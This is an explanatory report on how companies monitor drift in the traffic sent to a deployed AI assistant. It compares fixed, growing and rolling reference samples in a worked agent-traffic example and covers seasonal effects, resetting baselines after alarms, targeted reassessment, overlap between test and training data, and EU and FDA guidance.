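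The choice matters most when use changes slowly. Suppose agents make up 5% of an assistant's traffic at assessment, and their share grows by 2 percentage points a month. The monitor raises an alarm when the total variation distance reaches 5 points. The model fails on 100 of every 100,000 agent tasks and 5 of every 100,000 other inputs, and the safety claim allows 30 failures per 100,000 overall.

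| Month | Agents' share of traffic | Distance from fixed reference | Distance from growing reference | Distance from previous month | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 11% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 17% | 12 | 7 | 2 | 21.2 |
| 11 | 27% | 22 | 12 | 2 | 30.7 |
| 12 | 29% | 24 | 13 | 2 | 32.6 |

With a one-month rolling reference, the monitor shows a 2-point change every month and never raises an alarm, even though the claim becomes false in month 11. With the fixed reference, it raises an alarm in month 3, eight months before the claim becomes false. With the growing reference, it raises an alarm in month 4, but newer data dilute the reference, so after a year the monitor shows only 13 points of a 24-point change.

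A longer rolling window, covering the previous four months, would give a reading of 5 and trigger an alarm. The engineer could also leave a gap and compare each month with the one three months earlier, which would give a reading of 6. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) tested an existing method that uses such a gap and found that it tended to report one gradual change as two, one at the start and one at the end. Neither arrangement would detect slower growth. At half a point a month, the four-month window would give a reading of 1.25 indefinitely, while the fixed reference would trigger an alarm in month ten.

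### Sudden changes and seasons

Rolling references are better at catching sudden changes. By month 12, the monitor with the fixed reference has been raising alarms for ten months, so the company would learn little from another one. If a fault then cut the agents' share from 29% to 19% overnight, the distance from the fixed reference would fall from 24 to 14, which looks like an improvement. The distance from a rolling reference would jump to 10 and set off an alarm.

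Rolling references can also prevent alarms about seasonal changes. Suppose homework questions rise from 10% of traffic in August to 22% in November, by 4 points a month, and fall back at the same pace in spring. A fixed reference from August would cause an alarm every October, while a one-month rolling reference would never cause one. This works only if traffic changes gradually. If all the students came back in the same week, the rolling reference would cause an alarm too.

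Window length involves a similar trade-off. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of detectors that mostly track a model's performance, concludes that short windows are better at finding sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while long windows may miss rapid ones. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes seasonal effects and keeps the trend, but the company needs a year of stored traffic.

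A company can also run two monitors, one with a rolling reference and one with a fixed reference. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift detection for e-commerce, used a rolling reference on one dataset and a fixed one on another, and found that the fixed one took much less computation. For a chat assistant, the rolling monitor could look for faults and sudden waves of attacks, and the fixed one could check whether the safety evidence still matches live traffic.

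### How much failure rates vary under one model

OpenAI's data give some idea of how quickly a reference can go out of date. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in failure rates within a deployment with the change between adjacent deployments. They excluded weeks with less than half the median number of conversations, as well as GPT-5.4, because its data covered too little of its deployment. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between deployments, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger.

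Taken at face value, this means a company can't rely on a failure rate to stay the same just because the model has, although a new model is more likely to bring a very large change. Because of the variation within deployments, Williams and colleagues suspected that more recent traffic would have suited their forecasts better. But they warn that OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of each conversation) and made other adjustments during these deployments, so some of the variation may have come from OpenAI's changes rather than from users.

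Some of it is probably also chance. If the weekly rates come from the samples listed in the paper, GPT-5's 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks average about 14,000 a week. A failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 conversations would appear once or twice a week, so its measured rate could easily double or fall to zero even if nothing had changed. No model's sample ran for more than 14 weeks, which is too short to distinguish a seasonal change from a lasting trend.

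The suggestion to use recent data also doesn't justify updating a drift reference automatically. When OpenAI replays recent conversations through a new model, it grades the answers, so it has failure rates for the newer sample. A monitor that only replaces last month's inputs with this month's has no failure rates for the new inputs.

### Replacing the reference after an alarm

An alarm from a fixed reference means that live traffic has moved away from the inputs behind the safety claim. If the company responds by storing current traffic as the new reference, the measured distance drops to zero and the alarm stops. But nobody has counted failures on the new inputs, so the safety evidence is still as far from real use as it was before.

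The reference should be replaced only when there is new safety evidence on the new inputs. A rolling reference breaks this rule every month. A detector that adjusts its own window, keeping old samples until it finds drift and then dropping them, would break it too. Discarding old data is sensible for keeping a classifier up to date, because recent data are the best guide to what it will see next, but it is a mistake when the aim is to check an old safety claim.

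Health-service statisticians have a similar problem with control charts, which show whether a measure has moved outside its normal range. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) advises staff to recalculate that range only if the change is statistically significant, has a real cause they can identify, and has lasted long enough.

The guide illustrates this with dice. The first 15 rolls represent successful patient outcomes under an old treatment. The next 12, with 20 added to each, represent a better treatment. The last three represent a setback and come from a die with only the faces 4, 5 and 6, with 10 added to each roll. Staff who never recalculated the range would miss the setback, because scores of 14 to 16 are still far above the original 1 to 6. Staff who recalculated it from only four of the improved scores would get false signals in three later weeks. Staff who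 waited and then recalculated it from all the data since the new treatment began would see the setback.

NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* likewise recommends freezing the baseline during improvement work, to give later results a stable point of comparison.

The three NHS conditions aren't enough for AI drift. The hospital chart plots outcomes, so it shows whether the new level is better or worse, while a drift monitor plots inputs. The growth in agent use meets all three conditions because it is significant, has a known cause and lasts all year, but the company might still not know how often the model fails on the new agent tasks.

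### What repeated assessment costs

A company might reply that it doesn't have the resources for a new safety assessment after every alarm. In the agent example, replacing the reference each time would require new assessments in months 3, 6, 9 and 12. If each one meant grading 100,000 conversations, someone at the company would soon propose raising the alarm threshold instead.

However, the new evidence can be limited to what has changed. In month three, all the growth is in agent tasks. If the company grades 20,000 of them and finds 20 failures, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is about 145 per 100,000. Agent tasks make up 11% of traffic, so if the old rate of 5 per 100,000 still holds for everything else, the overall rate is at most about 20 per 100,000, under the ceiling of 30.

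The EU's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), doesn't require companies that repeat a full risk assessment to redo the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

A company can also work out in advance how much change its evidence can support. With the failure rates in the example, the claim holds until agents reach about 26% of traffic. The company could write that limit into its safety case and plan the next assessment around it. US medical-device rules allow something similar for product updates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can make changes consistent with the plan without filing the supplement generally required for changes to an approved device, provided the device remains safe and effective. These plans cover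 changes to the device, so applying the idea to changes in what users send would extend it.

The alarm threshold has to change along with the reference. After the assessment in month nine, the failure rate is about 27 per 100,000, and another 3.3 points of growth in agent use would raise it above the ceiling. An alarm still set at 5 points would go off in month 12, a month after the claim became false.

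Seasonal changes in traffic require less grading than trends because they recur. If the company has graded a sample of autumn traffic and hasn't changed the model or its instructions since, it can compare the next autumn's traffic with that sample instead of grading everything again.

A company that can't pay for new evidence can cap agent use at a level its existing evidence supports, narrow the claim to exclude agents, or leave the alarm on and record that the claim is in doubt. Each of these is better than resetting the reference, because people who rely on the claim can see what nobody has tested.

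### Changes that make an old reference invalid at once

Some changes call for a new assessment before any alarm, and the company usually knows about them because it made them.

After a change of model, people may send much the same inputs for weeks, so the drift score stays near zero. But the failure rates were measured on the old model. The company can keep the stored inputs and replay them through the new model, but it needs to count the failures again.

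New tools change an assistant's inputs. If it gains access to users' email, people will ask it to handle their email, and it will read messages from strangers. Samples taken before the change won't include these requests or messages.

A new business customer can do the same, and the company usually knows when that customer will start. In the March example, the company could have tested the assistant on the clinic-booking app's likely questions before the app went live, instead of waiting for health questions to become a larger share of traffic.

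Drift is harder to monitor when the system prompt changes. A monitor that records only users' messages shows no drift, while one that compares whole inputs may report its maximum drift after a harmless change in wording. The company would learn more by running the same test prompts under the old and new instructions and comparing the failures.

The EU code also ties its risk process to events like these. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies must carry out the process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. For lighter evaluations, companies can define the trigger by time, by who has access to the model, or by the model's affordances, meaning what it can do and through which tools.

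### When live traffic becomes tests and training data

Replacing a reference with newer data causes another problem if the same traffic also supplies test and training data. Suppose reviewers find 500 failures in June's conversations. The company adds 200 to its safety evaluation set and trains the next model on the other 300. The evaluation and training sets now look more like live traffic, so the drift score measured against either set falls, and the next model does better on the tests.

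Some of this improvement is real, since the tests have become more realistic and the model has learned from its mistakes. But the early traffic, the post-training data and the evaluation set now share a source, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than if they were independent. If the reviewers overlooked a kind of failure in June, it will be missing from both the new tests and the new training data.

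This overlap could occur at OpenAI, which draws both its Challenging Prompts and its replayed conversations from real use. A company in this position needs to record how it has used each conversation.

The company can keep some independence between training and evaluation by randomly dividing the logs, before anyone reads them, into one part for training, another for writing tests, and a sealed part for measuring failure rates. It should divide them by user instead of by conversation, because heavy users often send the same template many times. If the model then does much better on the recycled failures than on similar requests in the sealed part, it has probably learned those particular prompts better than the general lesson. The company would have to seal a new sample from time to time, since the old one also becomes outdated.

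To protect the independence of outside evaluations, companies that sign the EU code agree not to train their models on the inputs or outputs of the evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission.

### Official guidance on baselines

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires companies to monitor their models after release but leaves the choice of baseline to them. It lists 11 example monitoring methods, including user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs, but none is a comparison with a stored reference. The code also requires companies to review their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. The review must consider how people are expected to use the models over the following year.

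The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further on drift, though not on references, in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the agency expects a manufacturer's monitoring plan to include ways to identify changes in performance, find their causes, such as drift in the inputs, and respond to them. The manufacturer would look at performance first and use drift to explain a decline, which is easier for a device whose results doctors can check than for a chat assistant.

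FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that retrospective tests and static benchmarks may help establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The request is explicitly not guidance, and it doesn't specify a reference period. It asks manufacturers and others what timeframe they use to evaluate performance in clinical use, and what triggers a more intensive assessment. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. According to MedTech Dive, the head of the FDA's device centre has since said that it plans to issue final guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime.
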